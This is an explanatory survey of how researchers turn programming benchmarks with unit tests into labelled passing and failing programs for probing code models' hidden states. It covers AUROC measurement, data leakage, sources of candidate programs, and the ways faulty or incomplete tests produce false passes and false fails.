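# Datasets of passing, failing and omitted programs for probing what code models know about correctness

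## Programming problems, unit tests and probes

Programming problems that come with unit tests provide labelled examples of correct and incorrect code. A unit test runs a program on one input and compares the output with the expected output. An implementation is labelled "pass" if it passes every test in the problem's test suite and "fail" otherwise. Researchers use these programs to study what language models can tell about whether code works. They compare the labels with a model's answers to direct questions, the probabilities it assigns to text, and the numbers it computes internally. Some examples omit the implementation so that researchers can measure how much a model predicts from the problem alone.

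The problem labelled HumanEval/121 gives a small example. It belongs to HumanEval, a benchmark (a fixed set of problems for comparing models) that Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, released together with OpenAI's code model Codex. The task is to write a function that takes a non-empty list of whole numbers and returns the sum of the odd numbers at even positions. Python counts positions from 0, so the even positions hold the first, third and fifth numbers, and so on. This implementation is correct:

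```python
def solution(lst):
    total = 0
    for position, value in enumerate(lst):
        if position % 2 == 0 and value % 2 == 1:
            total += value
    return total
```

This one is not:

```python
def solution(lst):
    total = 0
    for position, value in enumerate(lst):
        if position % 2 == 1 and value % 2 == 1:
            total += value
    return total
```

The two versions differ in a single character, and a programmer who counts positions from one could easily write the incorrect one. On the list [5, 8, 7, 1], the correct version adds 5 and 7 and returns 12. The incorrect version selects 8 and 1, keeps only the odd number and returns 1.

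That list is the first of seven tests in the copy of the problem on Hugging Face, a site that hosts datasets and models. The incorrect version fails six of them. It passes only on [2, 4, 8], where there are no odd numbers and both versions return 0. If [2, 4, 8] were the only test, both programs would be labeled as passing, so the accuracy of a label depends on the tests used to assign it.

HumanEval/121 was hard for early code models. A single program sampled from the 12-billion-parameter Codex had a 0.17 probability of passing. In *On LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness*, Ribeiro, Spiess and colleagues (2025) took a correct implementation and one with the same fault as above, and computed how likely CodeLlama 7B, an open code model, was to write each. The incorrect program got the higher probability. Asking the model how confident it was in each program also failed to rank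 the correct one first. The model's internal activations may still separate the two programs even though its output does not, and probes are used to test this.

### Why code, and which problems

Programs are easier to label than most other kinds of text because a computer can check them by running tests. A person usually has to decide whether a summary is good or a factual answer is true, and Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues note in *Measuring Coding Challenge Competence With APPS* that such judgements take time and money. Ribeiro and colleagues add that correctness in natural language depends on facts about the world, whereas a test suite defines in advance what counts as correct.

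Comparing a program's text with a known solution does not work as a test of correctness, though it would take even fewer resources. In HumanEval/121, the correct loop above shares little text with the benchmark's reference solution, a one-line expression that behaves the same way, but is nearly identical to the incorrect loop, which behaves differently. Chen and colleagues tested BLEU, a standard measure of text overlap, on four randomly chosen problems. The scores of correct and incorrect Codex programs overlapped too much to separate the two groups.

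Execution also makes it easy to collect many right and wrong answers to the same problem. Each answer is called a candidate, whether a person or a model wrote it. Comparing passing and failing candidates for one problem holds the problem fixed, which is very important for interpreting the results.

Most of the research uses a few benchmarks. HumanEval has 164 problems, with an average of 7.7 tests each, and some of the problems are about as hard as simple software interview questions. Chen and colleagues had people write the problems from scratch because the public code that Codex was trained on contained solutions to many existing problems.

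MBPP (Mostly Basic Programming Problems) is easier. For *Program Synthesis with Large Language Models*, Austin, Odena and colleagues (2021) paid crowdworkers to write 974 short Python tasks for entry-level programmers, each with a solution and three tests, then checked and edited 426 of them by hand. The EvalPlus project made a stricter version, MBPP+, by adding about 35 times as many tests and removing tasks whose original tests were wrong. Version 0.2.0 of MBPP+ has 378 problems.

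APPS is much larger and includes harder problems. Its 10,000 problems come from coding websites such as Codeforces and Kattis, and Hendrycks and colleagues sorted them into 3,639 introductory, 5,000 interview and 1,361 competition problems. The problems in the test half average 21.2 tests each.

The difficulty of BigCodeBench lies more in knowing software libraries than in devising algorithms. *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?* (Campos, Klassert and Ulges, 2026) describes its 1,140 problems as practical tasks that call such libraries. Ribeiro and colleagues found that its reference solutions average 10 lines, compared with 6.8 for HumanEval, but have slightly less branching.

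Jain, Han and colleagues (2024) built LiveCodeBench to deal with contamination, the presence of benchmark problems in a model's training data. Its contest problems have publication dates, so researchers can limit an evaluation to problems published after a model's training ended. The precaution was justified, because one DeepSeek model did markedly worse on LeetCode problems from after August 2023 than on earlier ones. The May 2024 version had 511 problems (182 easy, 206 medium and 123 hard) with about 17 tests each. As of July 2026, the latest release had 1,055 problems, according to systems-analysis.ru.

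A benchmark is most useful for this research when the model solves some of its problems but not all, so the right difficulty depends on the model. If every candidate passes, there are no failures to learn from. Campos and colleagues sampled ten candidates per problem from two open models released in 2025. On LiveCodeBench, 55.3% of the candidates from Qwen3-Coder-30B passed, as did 80.4% of those from gpt-oss-20b. On BigCodeBench, the pass rates were 40.2% and 45.8%. Both benchmarks therefore still give a usable mix of passing and failing programs for models of that size.

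### Hidden states and linear probes

A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words, parts of words or symbols. It represents each token as a vector, a list of numbers that is typically a few thousand long. The model's layers then revise these vectors in sequence, each mixing in information from earlier tokens. A token's vector after a given layer is called a hidden state.

In the models in these studies, information flows only forward through the text. The hidden state at the last token of a prompt can therefore reflect the whole prompt, while one at the end of the problem statement cannot reflect code that comes later. Studies therefore report the token position at which they record the hidden state. Campos and colleagues, for example, give the model the problem, a candidate program and a question about whether the candidate is correct, then record the hidden state at the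 last token, just before the model answers.

A probe is a small classifier that takes a hidden state as input and predicts some property of the text. *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016) introduced the linear version as a tool for studying what individual layers contribute. The usual choice for correctness is logistic regression. For a hidden state h, the probe computes

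p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w · h + b)))

Here w is a vector of weights, one for each number in h, and b is a single constant. The product w · h multiplies each number in the hidden state by its weight and adds up the results. The formula then squeezes the sum into a value between 0 and 1, which serves as the estimated probability that the candidate passes. Training adjusts w and b to make the loss

−[y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)]

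as small as possible on average over the training candidates, where y is 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. The language model itself stays unchanged throughout. Geometrically, w is a direction in the space of hidden states, and the further a candidate lies along it, the higher its score. A direction along which passing candidates tend to score higher than failing ones is a correctness direction.

A probe finds whatever information in the hidden states predicts the labels, which may not be an assessment of correctness. *LPASS* (2025), which uses probes to detect security flaws, mentions the number of lines of code as a typical property for a probe to predict. If failing programs in a dataset are longer than passing ones, a probe could do well by tracking length. A successful probe also does not show that the model uses the information. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) reviews the limitations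 of the method, which researchers first used widely on models of natural language.

A probe can also overfit. With a few thousand weights, it can fit a thousand training examples perfectly even if their labels are random, so its accuracy on those examples is uninformative. Researchers therefore train on one part of the data and report results on another. For code, all candidates for a problem have to go in the same part. If nine are in the training set and the tenth is in the test set, the probe can identify the problem and base its prediction on how the other nine did. Campos and colleagues keep each problem's candidates together and put 60% of the problems in the training set, 20% in a validation set and 20% in the test set. Researchers use a validation set to choose between versions of a method. Ribeiro and colleagues, for example, use theirs to choose which layer to read.

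### AUROC, pooled and within problems

The standard measure of how well a score separates passing from failing candidates is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It has a simpler reading as a probability. Pick one passing and one failing candidate at random. Then

AUROC = P(the passing one scores higher) + ½ P(the two scores are equal)

A value of 1 means that every passing candidate scores above every failing one, and random scores would give 0.5. Only the order of the scores matters, so the measure needs no cut-off between "pass" and "fail". *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026) reports 0.881 for a probe that predicts pass or fail, and 0.657 for a prediction from prompt length alone.

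Pooled AUROC compares passing and failing candidates from the whole dataset, even if they belong to different problems. Within-problem AUROC compares only candidates for the same problem. The two can differ widely. For example, suppose a dataset has an easy problem with 9 passing candidates and 1 failing one, and a hard problem with 1 passing candidate and 9 failing ones. Suppose also that a score ignores the code and gives every candidate for the easy problem 0.9 and every candidate for the hard problem 0.1.

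There are 10 passing and 10 failing candidates, which makes 100 pairs:

| Passing candidate from | Failing candidate from | Pairs | Result | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy problem | Hard problem | 9 × 9 = 81 | Passing one scores higher | 81 |
| Easy problem | Easy problem | 9 × 1 = 9 | Tie | 4.5 |
| Hard problem | Hard problem | 1 × 9 = 9 | Tie | 4.5 |
| Hard problem | Easy problem | 1 × 1 = 1 | Failing one scores higher | 0 |

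The credits add up to 90, so the pooled AUROC is 0.90. Only the 18 pairs in the two middle rows compare candidates for the same problem, and all of them are ties, so the within-problem AUROC is 0.50, which is chance level. The pooled AUROC is high even though the score contains no information about any individual program.

Bulut (2026), in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, writes the relation as a weighted average:

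pooled AUROC = λ × (within-problem AUROC) + (1 − λ) × (between-problem AUROC)

The weight λ is the share of passing–failing pairs that come from the same problem. It is 0.18 in the example but far smaller in real datasets with hundreds of problems, because two candidates picked at random almost always belong to different problems. *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* (2026), which examines how a model's certainty relates to the correctness of its reasoning, found that on average 99.05% of the pairs in its data came from different questions. At that weight, improving a score's AUROC within questions from chance to perfect would raise the pooled AUROC by only about 0.005, if its ranking across questions stayed the same. For one certainty measure in the study, the AUROC was 0.583 on pairs from the same question and 0.801 on pairs from different questions, so the pooled value of 0.799 barely reflected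 the weaker ranking within questions.

Scores like the artificial one in the example do about as well on real data. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (2026) examines how to predict which runs will fail for AI agents, models that work through a task in many steps. A score based only on task difficulty had a pooled AUROC of 0.9454 but exactly 0.5000 within tasks. In *Hard Issue, Weak Model, or Bad Run?* (2026), a similar comparison for coding agents, a difficulty score reached 0.92 pooled, while predictors that used the run itself reached only 0.62 to 0.63.

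Bulut found the same pattern in mathematics, which undercuts an earlier study's claim that hidden states from the first few tokens of a model's reasoning predict whether the final answer will be right. Bulut's close reconstruction of that study's probe had a pooled AUROC of 0.849 after four tokens, but its AUROC within problems was 0.496, which is chance. The original study collected only one attempt per problem, so there are no same-problem pairs, λ is zero, and its data cannot be used to test whether the probe detects anything beyond difficulty.

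Pooled AUROC is still useful for some purposes. If someone can run only a limited number of tests, a score that tracks problem difficulty can help them find the problems a model is likely to get wrong. But such a score doesn't help them choose among ten candidate programs for the same problem. Within-problem AUROC is the relevant measure for that choice, and for any claim that a model's hidden states distinguish working programs from broken ones.

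## Turning problems with tests into labelled examples

A within-problem comparison needs both passing and failing candidates for the same problem. Benchmarks usually supply only a problem, a test suite and one solution, so researchers have to build the labelled examples themselves. Their choices determine which properties other than correctness a probe could use to predict the label.

### The procedure

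Most studies go through the same seven steps, though not always in this order.

1. Choose problems. Each one needs a test suite, and the model should solve some of the problems but not all. Large collections also contain repeats. Puri, Kung and colleagues (2021), in *CodeNet*, combined the problems of two contest websites and found identical ones listed separately. If both copies stay in, one can end up in the training data and the other in the test data, which defeats step 7.

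2. Collect candidates. These can be reference solutions, samples from a model or programs that people submitted to a contest website. Sampling needs some randomness. At temperature 0, a setting at which a model always picks the most likely next token, ten samples would be ten copies of the same program.

3. Run the tests. A script takes the code out of each response, runs it on every test and records the outcome. With too few tests, faulty programs get a passing label. *PROBE* (2026) took 1,651 problems from CodeNet, most of which came with a single test. Its authors collected more tests from the original websites and had a language model write new inputs for the 255 problems that were still short.

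4. Filter. Some responses contain no program, and some programs appear more than once. If the duplicates stay in, a program that the model wrote eight times counts eight times.

5. Balance or pair. If 80% of the candidates pass, a classifier that calls everything correct is right 80% of the time. Researchers can train on equal numbers of passing and failing candidates, or match each passing candidate with a failing one for the same problem.

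6. Write the prompt. Passing and failing candidates have to appear in the same wording. Ribeiro, Abdulsattar and colleagues (2026), in *On the Robustness of LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness*, tried a prompt that asks for a correct implementation above the passing program and for an incorrect one above the failing program. That wording gives away the label, so they used it only to find a correctness direction and never to test one. For an omitted implementation, the prompt stops after the problem statement.

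7. Split by problem. All candidates for a problem go into the training set, the validation set or the test set together.

A mistake in step 7 does the most damage, because a probe can then score a test candidate by how other candidates for the same problem did. Suppose a researcher has ten candidates per problem and randomly assigns each one to training with probability 80% or testing with probability 20%. The chance that a test candidate has none of the other nine in the training set is 0.2⁹, or about one in two million. The probe can then behave like the score in the AUROC example above, which did not depend on the code.

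*Static Prediction of Runtime Errors by Learning to Execute Programs* (2022) keeps all submissions to a CodeNet problem in one part of its 80:10:10 split to avoid this kind of leakage. Leakage can also occur across programming languages, if a probe is trained on Python programs for a problem and tested on C++ programs for the same one. Campos and colleagues, who have candidates in Python, C++ and Java for the same problems, prevent this by splitting the problems once for all three languages.

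Even when the data is split by problem, a probe can still learn general features of hard problems, such as long statements. Only comparing programs written for the same problem rules this out.

Filtering can change a dataset as much as the choice of benchmark does. For *Introspective Uncertainty Estimation for LLM-Based Code Generation* (2026), a thesis on predicting whether generated code is correct, the author sampled ten responses per problem from four open models and cut each response off at 4,000 tokens. The outcomes on LiveCodeBench's 1,055 problems were:

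| Model | Passed every test | Failed a test | No program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder | 5,561 | 3,963 | 1,026 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 6,488 | 1,504 | 2,558 |
| Nemotron-3-Nano | 4,641 | 663 | 5,246 |
| Olmo 3.1 Instruct | 4,551 | 3,381 | 2,618 |

Nemotron and Olmo often used their whole allowance on reasoning before writing any code, and gpt-oss sometimes refused. If responses without a program counted as failures, they would make up 89% of Nemotron's failing class, and a probe could do well by detecting unfinished text. The thesis drops these responses, which raises Nemotron's pass rate from 44% of all responses to 87.5% of the remaining programs.

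An imbalance of that size inflates some measures. The F1 score combines precision (the share of programs classified as correct that are correct) and recall (the share of correct programs that are classified as correct). The thesis's best F1 score for a probe on a single token is 0.958, for Nemotron on LiveCodeBench, but calling every program correct would score about 0.93.

Equal numbers of passing and failing programs would fix that problem, but a probe that tracked program length would still beat chance. Failing programs tend to come from harder problems, which take longer programs. In one of the thesis's LiveCodeBench sets for Qwen3-Coder, easy problems account for 43% of all programs but only 11% of the failing ones. The failing programs average 25.3 lines, against 18.5 for the whole set. Pairing within problems removes most of the difference in length because both programs attempt the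 same task.

The researcher then runs each prompt through the model and records the hidden states. The thesis used vLLM, a fast system that doesn't expose hidden states, to generate the programs, and then replayed the text through a slower system to record them. Token probabilities differed slightly between the two systems, so the recorded states only approximate those from the original generation.

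### Where the candidates come from

Each source of candidates brings in its own differences between passing and failing programs.

| Source | Who decides the label | What else may differ between passing and failing candidates |
|---|---|---|
| Reference solutions | The benchmark's authors | Author and style, if the failing candidates come from a model |
| The probed model | The test suite | How hard the problem is for that model |
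| Other models | The test suite | Which model wrote the program, and how hard the problem is for it |
| Human submissions | The contest website | The programmer's skill and habits |

Reference solutions are the easiest way to get correct code, but most problems have only one and it never fails, so failing programs have to come from elsewhere. Ribeiro, Abdulsattar and colleagues describe a pair for HumanEval/121 in which the reference is a one-line expression and the failing program is a loop that a model wrote. They point out that the two programs also use different variable names and test for odd numbers in different ways. These differences are unrelated to the fault, which is that the loop visits the wrong positions.

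A classifier can easily pick up differences of this kind. In *AIGCodeSet*, Demirok and Kutlu (2024) trained simple classifiers to tell human programs from those of three language models. One, a support vector machine, caught 70% of the programs that the models had written from scratch, and 79% of the programs it flagged were from a model. When a model had only corrected a person's wrong program, the same classifier caught 5%, presumably because most of the person's code was still there. If every passing candidate is a reference solution and every failing one comes from a model, a probe could score well by recognising who wrote the program.

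The results of Ribeiro and colleagues suggest that the models' probabilities do reflect such differences. Four models each chose among a BigCodeBench reference solution and three failing programs from other models by picking the program with the highest average token probability. They picked the reference only 5% to 6% of the time, far below the 25% expected from guessing, probably because code from other models is more predictable to them than the reference solutions.

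Samples from the probed model avoid this problem, since the passing and failing candidates come from the same model. They also contain the mistakes that the model actually makes. *Correctness Assessment of Code Generated by Large Language Models Using Internal Representations* (2025) uses such samples for 164 HumanEval problems, 500 MBPP problems and 1,825 tasks from DevEval, a benchmark in which new code has to fit into an existing project. But each model then has its own dataset, so a probe may do better on one model than on another because of differences in the programs rather than in the hidden states.

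Using programs sampled from a separate model gives every probed model the same candidates. Tambon and Papadakis (2026), in *Inferring Code Correctness from Specification*, asked three models to judge programs from an older fourth model, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B. They chose it to prevent bias, which is sensible because language models tend to favour their own output. From ten samples for each of 119 LiveCodeBench problems, they kept one correct program, one incorrect program or both, depending on what the model had produced.

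PROBE offers far more variety, with 150 solutions per problem: five samples from each of six models in each of five programming languages. But *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026), which examines whether different models fail on the same inputs, could not use the collection as it stood, so it selected a subset of the problems and built new test suites for them.

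### Human submissions

Contest websites run every submission against their own tests, so their archives come with labels. CodeNet (Puri et al.), the largest such collection in common use, contains 13,916,868 submissions to 4,053 problems from AIZU and AtCoder. The sites accepted 53.6% of them and marked 29.5% as giving a wrong answer. The rest crashed, failed to compile, or exceeded a time, memory or output limit, except for a few that the sites never judged. The programs are in 55 languages; 57% are in C++ and about 3.3 million are in Python.

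Unlike model samples, these submissions come from people ranging from beginners to experienced programmers. A beginner's failing program may also be poorly written, so a probe could learn to recognise poor style instead of incorrectness. CodeNet records an anonymous user ID and a date for every submission, so researchers can control for style by pairing a person's failing attempt with the same person's later accepted one. Codeflaws, a 2017 collection of 7,436 programs from the contest site Codeforces, already pairs rejected submissions with accepted ones and sorts the faults into 39 classes.

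Archives also contain many near-duplicates. Puri and colleagues count two programs as near-duplicates if the overlap between their sets of tokens exceeds a threshold. They warn that near-duplicates can greatly inflate a classifier's measured performance.

Researchers often cannot check CodeNet's labels themselves. The labels come from the website's tests, but CodeNet includes test data for only 51% of its problems, and usually only a sample of the website's tests for a problem. CodeNet has also been public since 2021, so newer models may have been trained on its programs.

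CoCoClaNeL is a smaller and more recent collection, with 654 programs for 163 Codeforces problems from the first half of 2024. Tambon and Papadakis used it as their second dataset. They removed two problems with incomplete descriptions and took one correct and one incorrect program for each of the others, though some problems had no correct program.

Codeforces also produces failing programs that passed the preset tests, because contestants can earn points by finding an input that breaks a rival's submission. Hort and Moonen (2025), in *Codehacks*, collected 288,617 of these successful attacks on 5,578 problems. The site's rules for crawlers kept them from downloading the submissions, so they matched the attacks to an older archive. This recovered the code of 2,196 broken programs, all of which would have been labelled as passing if only the preset tests had been used.

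### Two datasets in detail

Ribeiro and colleagues wanted to repeat, with code, an earlier truthfulness experiment in which a model picks one of four answers. No code benchmark had that format, so they built two datasets that did. In each, the correct option is the reference solution and the three incorrect options are failing programs from other models. Those models had to fail often, but their failing programs still had to look plausible.

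For HumanEval, three small models (Llama-3.2-3B, Gemma-3-1B and Granite-3.3-2B) each wrote ten programs per problem at temperature 1, giving 30 attempts per problem and 4,920 in all. Problems stayed in the set only if at least three attempts failed, which left 151 of the 164.

The programs for BigCodeBench came from the published outputs of three much stronger models, Llama-3.3-70B, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash. Each model had only one output per problem, so a problem could supply three failures only if all three models failed it. This left 457 of the 1,140 problems.

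They then split each set ten times, each time using 10% of the problems to find a correctness direction, 10% to choose a layer and 80% for testing. To find the direction, they paired each problem's reference solution with a randomly chosen failure, which gave 15 pairs for HumanEval and 46 for BigCodeBench. They also tried finding the direction on two other sources: 97 MBPP+ problems with failed attempts by GPT-4, and 20 problems generated by a Llama model, each with a correct and an incorrect solution. They used a quarter of these problems at a time, so some directions came from just five pairs.

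Campos and colleagues started from the probed model. Qwen3-Coder-30B and gpt-oss-20b each wrote ten programs per problem at temperature 1 and later judged their own work. The researchers dropped responses without a program, duplicates, and candidates whose prompt ran to more than 2,048 tokens. They made the 60/20/20 split three times, with different test problems each time. To compare languages, they took 454 LiveCodeBench problems from October 2024 to May 2025 and had the models solve them in Python, C++ and Java. The evaluation sets of the first division were:

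| Evaluation set | Qwen3-Coder-30B: problems | Candidates | Pass rate | gpt-oss-20b: problems | Candidates | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiveCodeBench | 208 | 1,646 | 55.3% | 189 | 1,588 | 80.4% |
| BigCodeBench | 456 | 3,240 | 40.2% | 456 | 4,533 | 45.8% |
| Recent problems, Python | 178 | 1,423 | 41.7% | 150 | 1,140 | 76.8% |
| Recent problems, C++ | 175 | 1,448 | 24.0% | 147 | 1,116 | 68.4% |
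| Recent problems, Java | 179 | 1,486 | 37.5% | 141 | 1,069 | 59.8% |

Without filtering, 456 problems would give 4,560 candidates. On BigCodeBench, filtering removed only 27 of these for gpt-oss but 1,320 for Qwen3-Coder. Most of the candidates removed for Qwen3-Coder were probably duplicates, since none of the model's 11,400 responses in the thesis lacked a program. The thesis used the same benchmark and a similar sampling method.

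The pass rates range from 24.0% to 80.4%. Campos and colleagues trained the probe on a balanced set of 512 passing and 512 failing candidates. To find a correctness direction with the method of Ribeiro and colleagues, they used one passing and one failing candidate from each training problem that had both.

### Which problems remain

Pairs can come only from problems with mixed outcomes. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, the chance that ten attempts include both a pass and a failure is

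1 − p¹⁰ − (1 − p)¹⁰

If a model solves a problem with probability p, ten independent samples will include both passing and failing programs 99.8% of the time when p is 0.5, 65% when p is 0.9 and only about 10% when p is 0.99. Problems that the model almost always or almost never solves therefore mostly drop out. Among the rest, a problem with five passing and five failing candidates contributes 25 pairs to a within-problem AUROC, while one with nine and one contributes 9. The measure therefore mainly describes problems of medium difficulty for the model.

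The problems on which a model writes both passing and failing programs differ from model to model. A stronger model does this on harder problems, so within-problem results for two models may come from largely separate sets of problems.

The four-choice sets of Ribeiro and colleagues have a different bias, because they exclude only easy problems. Each problem needs three failed attempts but no successful one, since the reference solution serves as the correct choice. This requirement removes 13 problems (8%) from HumanEval and 60% of the problems from BigCodeBench. The BigCodeBench problems that remain are those that three strong models all failed to solve. When the four probed models later wrote their own solutions, a randomly chosen solution passed 1.6% to 7.6% of the time on the BigCodeBench set and 35.5% to 76.9% of the time on the HumanEval set. Requiring every model to fail may also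 favour problems with faulty tests or unclear statements, where a good program can fail.

As models improve, easy benchmarks produce fewer failures. Ribeiro and colleagues chose models of one to three billion parameters for HumanEval because such models do reasonably well on it and are small enough to run locally, so collecting many attempts was practical. In their later ranking experiment, Qwen2.5-Coder, one of the larger models they probed, solved 85.1% of the test problems with one attempt each, leaving few failures. Failures were also scarce on LiveCodeBench, a harder benchmark, where Nemotron's 10,550 responses included only 663 failing programs, although many of its other failed responses did not produce a program.

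Filters for missing code strengthen the selection, because responses without a program are more common on hard problems. One method that Campos and colleagues tested needs at least five non-empty responses per problem, or ten on BigCodeBench. A problem counts as solved if at least half of the candidates pass. Qwen3-Coder had solved none of the 40 problems where it fell short of this minimum number of responses, and gpt-oss had solved 47 of its 143.

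The pass rate depends on how a problem is worded, as well as on the model and the benchmark. BigCodeBench comes with a short version of each task that leaves out the examples. When *Introspective Uncertainty Estimation for LLM-Based Code Generation* put the examples back, Qwen3-Coder's passing programs rose from 5,348 to 6,743 out of 11,400, and the other three models improved as well.

### Label formats

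The pass/fail label is the most common format. A program that fails one test out of a hundred gets the same label as one that fails them all.

The share of tests passed keeps that information. CodeNet records it for submissions to AIZU, for instance as 4/4. *OpenCodeInstruct* (2025), a large training set for code models, stores it for every solution, based on ten tests that a language model wrote. Most shares are at or near 0 or 1, so the finer scale separates fewer programs than one might expect.

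The share of tests a program passes is useful for finding subtle faults. *Learning to Generate Unit Tests for Automated Debugging* (2025) builds its hard set from incorrect programs that pass between 50% and 95% of the tests, on the grounds that their errors are less obvious. The resulting 170 programs pass 74.8% of their tests on average, compared with 24.2% in the set without this requirement. But the share depends on which inputs the test authors chose. For example, the incorrect program for HumanEval/121 passes one test in seven, but it would look nearly correct if most of the test lists had no odd numbers.

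Error types describe how a program failed. Codeforces can return 15 verdicts, which *CCT-Code* (2023) sorts into four groups: accepted, wrong, defective and impossible to judge. A program that runs out of time counts as wrong, and one that crashes counts as defective. A pass/fail label puts both in the same class as a program that gives a wrong answer. Error types matter for probing because some failures are easier to see in the code than others. One program may exceed the time limit even though its logic is right, while another may crash because of a misspelt variable name.

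Labels can also apply to single lines. In *Introspective Uncertainty Estimation for LLM-Based Code Generation*, a second model tries up to four times to repair each failing program with as few changes as possible. If a repair passes the tests, the lines it changed are labelled faulty. When the author checked 100 of the labelled programs by hand, the labels matched the real fault in nearly 90% of them. Faulty lines are rare in such data, making up 1.2% of all lines in the Qwen3-Coder set that keeps only small repairs.

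The last two formats compare candidates. A pair has one passing and one failing candidate for the same problem, and it counts as correct if the passing one scores higher. Guessing is right half the time. The share of correct pairs is the within-problem AUROC, apart from the treatment of ties. With four options, the correct program has to score higher than all three failing ones, and guessing is right 25% of the time.

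Results in these two formats are not interchangeable. Suppose a score ranks the correct program above the incorrect one in 80% of pairs drawn from four-choice sets. Selection accuracy, the share of sets in which the correct program ranks first, is also 80% if the correct program always ranks first or last, but only 40% if it always ranks first or second, because the same number of errors is then spread over more sets. For four-choice sets without ties, a pairwise accuracy of a means that selection accuracy can lie anywhere between 3a − 2 (or zero, if that is negative) and a.

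## How far a passed test suite shows that a program is correct

All of these formats take their labels from a test suite. A pass shows only that a program gave the expected output on the tested inputs, so a wrong program can pass if the tests miss its fault (a false pass). A correct program can also fail if a test is wrong, too strict, or checks for something that the problem statement leaves out (a false fail).

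HumanEval/58 asks for the distinct elements that two lists share, in sorted order. Liu, Xia and colleagues (2023), in *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?*, give an example of a false pass on this problem. In outline, ChatGPT's program did this:

```python
def common(l1, l2):
    shared = sorted(set(l1) & set(l2))
    return list(set(shared))
```

The last line undoes the sorting, because a Python set does not preserve order. Small numbers often come out of a set in ascending order, so the program returns [2, 3] for [5, 3, 2, 8] and [3, 2], and it passes every test in HumanEval. But if both lists are [6, 8, 1], it returns [8, 1, 6] instead of [1, 6, 8].

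A problem in MBPP shows how a false fail can happen. It asks for a function that converts a binary number to decimal, and this is a reasonable answer:

```python
def bin_to_dec(b):
    return int(b, 2)
```

The function works if a test supplies the binary number as text, "100", but stops with an error if the test supplies the number 100. Uniyal, Singh and colleagues (2024) point out in *One-to-many testing for code generation from (just) natural language* that the problem statement doesn't specify which type the input should be.

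### Adding tests to find false passes

Liu and colleagues built EvalPlus, the project behind MBPP+, to find false passes. For each HumanEval problem, they gave ChatGPT the reference solution and some existing tests and had it generate about 30 new inputs. A script then altered these inputs at random, for example by adding 1 to a number or repeating an item in a list, to produce up to 1,000 more. The reference solution supplied the expected outputs. The average number of tests per problem rose from 9.6 to 764.1. A few problems with over 100 randomised checks raise the original average.

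GPT-4 wrote one program for each of the 164 HumanEval problems. Of these, 145 passed the original tests but only 125 passed the extended ones, so 20 of the 145 passing labels (14%) were wrong. By the same calculation, 13% of ChatGPT's passing programs were wrong, compared with 6% for Phind-CodeLlama, an open model that overtook ChatGPT on the extended tests. These models are from 2023, but any dataset that pools programs from several models may have less reliable labels for some models than for others.

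The choice of tests matters more than the number. Liu and colleagues also made a small version with about 16 tests per problem, and GPT-4's pass rate on it was 78.0%, close to the 76.2% on the full set. With tests selected only to run every branch of the reference solution, the pass rate was 86.0%, slightly below the original 88.4%. With tests selected to catch mutants, which are copies of a correct program with one small fault inserted, it was 82.9%. Selecting tests that caught wrong programs from other models was the most effective single criterion and lowered the pass rate to 78.7%.

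Contest websites test more thoroughly, but some incorrect programs still pass. In the data behind Codehacks, about four in ten of 1,002,339 attempts to break a rival's program succeeded, mostly by making it give a wrong answer rather than run too long. This success rate is not the rate of false passes, because contestants lose points for failed attempts and presumably target programs they already suspect. Hort and Moonen also cite a study of AtCoder, one of the two sites behind CodeNet, in which random tests found incorrect programs among those accepted for 43.1% of 939 problems. The study covered 541,552 accepted programs, or nearly 600 per problem, so a problem could count towards the 43.1% even if only one in several hundred of its accepted programs was wrong.

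### Faulty references and ambiguous problems

Extra tests make things worse if their expected outputs are wrong. Liu and colleagues found faults in 18 of HumanEval's own reference solutions, or 11% of the problems. Ten had wrong logic, five mishandled special cases such as an empty list, and three were too slow. HumanEval/124, for instance, asks whether a date is valid, and its reference solution rejects a date if

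```python
month in [4, 6, 9, 11] and day < 1 or day > 30
```

Python groups the "and" before the "or", so this condition rejects the 31st of every month, including 31 December. None of the original tests contains such a date, so correct programs still pass. But if someone used this reference solution to generate more tests, correct programs would start to fail.

Liu and colleagues rewrote all the reference solutions for the EvalPlus version of HumanEval. In *Benchmarking AI Models in Software Engineering*, a review of 273 benchmarks, Koohestani, de Bekker and colleagues (2025) report that other variants with more tests took their expected outputs from the faulty original solutions, and that translations into other programming languages copied the original errors. They then revised all 164 problems by hand to create HumanEvalNext, which took over 100 hours, plus 16 for an independent check.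 Ten open models scored on average 31.22 percentage points lower on HumanEvalNext than on the original, and 19.94 points lower than on the EvalPlus version. Not all of the drop reflects bad labels, because the revision also deliberately made the problems harder.

In MBPP, the main difficulty is that problem statements are ambiguous. Uniyal and colleagues wrote alternative sets of tests, up to 16 for one problem, to allow for different readings of a statement. One set might require a list of pairs and another a dictionary, and a program counts as correct if it passes every test in any one set. With the original tests, GPT-4o solved 62.9% of the problems at least once in 25 attempts. The alternative tests raised this to 78.5%, and clearer problem statements raised it to 88.2%. These prompts contained only the problem statement, but MBPP prompts often include the tests too. The tests show the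 expected format, so datasets built with such prompts should have fewer false fails of this kind.

### Tests from real software projects

SWE-bench Verified has 500 problems based on bug reports from 12 open-source Python projects. A model succeeds if its change to the project's code passes the tests that accompanied the human fix. Developers wrote those tests to check that particular fix, so they are likely to fail some correct solutions. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 problems that the company's o3 model did not consistently solve over 64 runs. Software engineers found serious flaws in 59.4% of them.

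In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required a specific detail of the implementation. One test file imports a function called `get_annotation`, a name that appears nowhere in the bug report, so a fix that gives the function any other name fails. In another 18.8%, the tests covered behaviour that the problem statement omits. One statement describes a single bug, while the tests check for that bug and two others.

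The audit concentrated on problems that a strong model often failed, so 59.4% overstates the share of flawed problems in the whole benchmark. But at least 82 of the 500 problems (16%) are flawed, well above the 5–10% error rate in an earlier estimate on Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page, which now labels the benchmark "Flawed".

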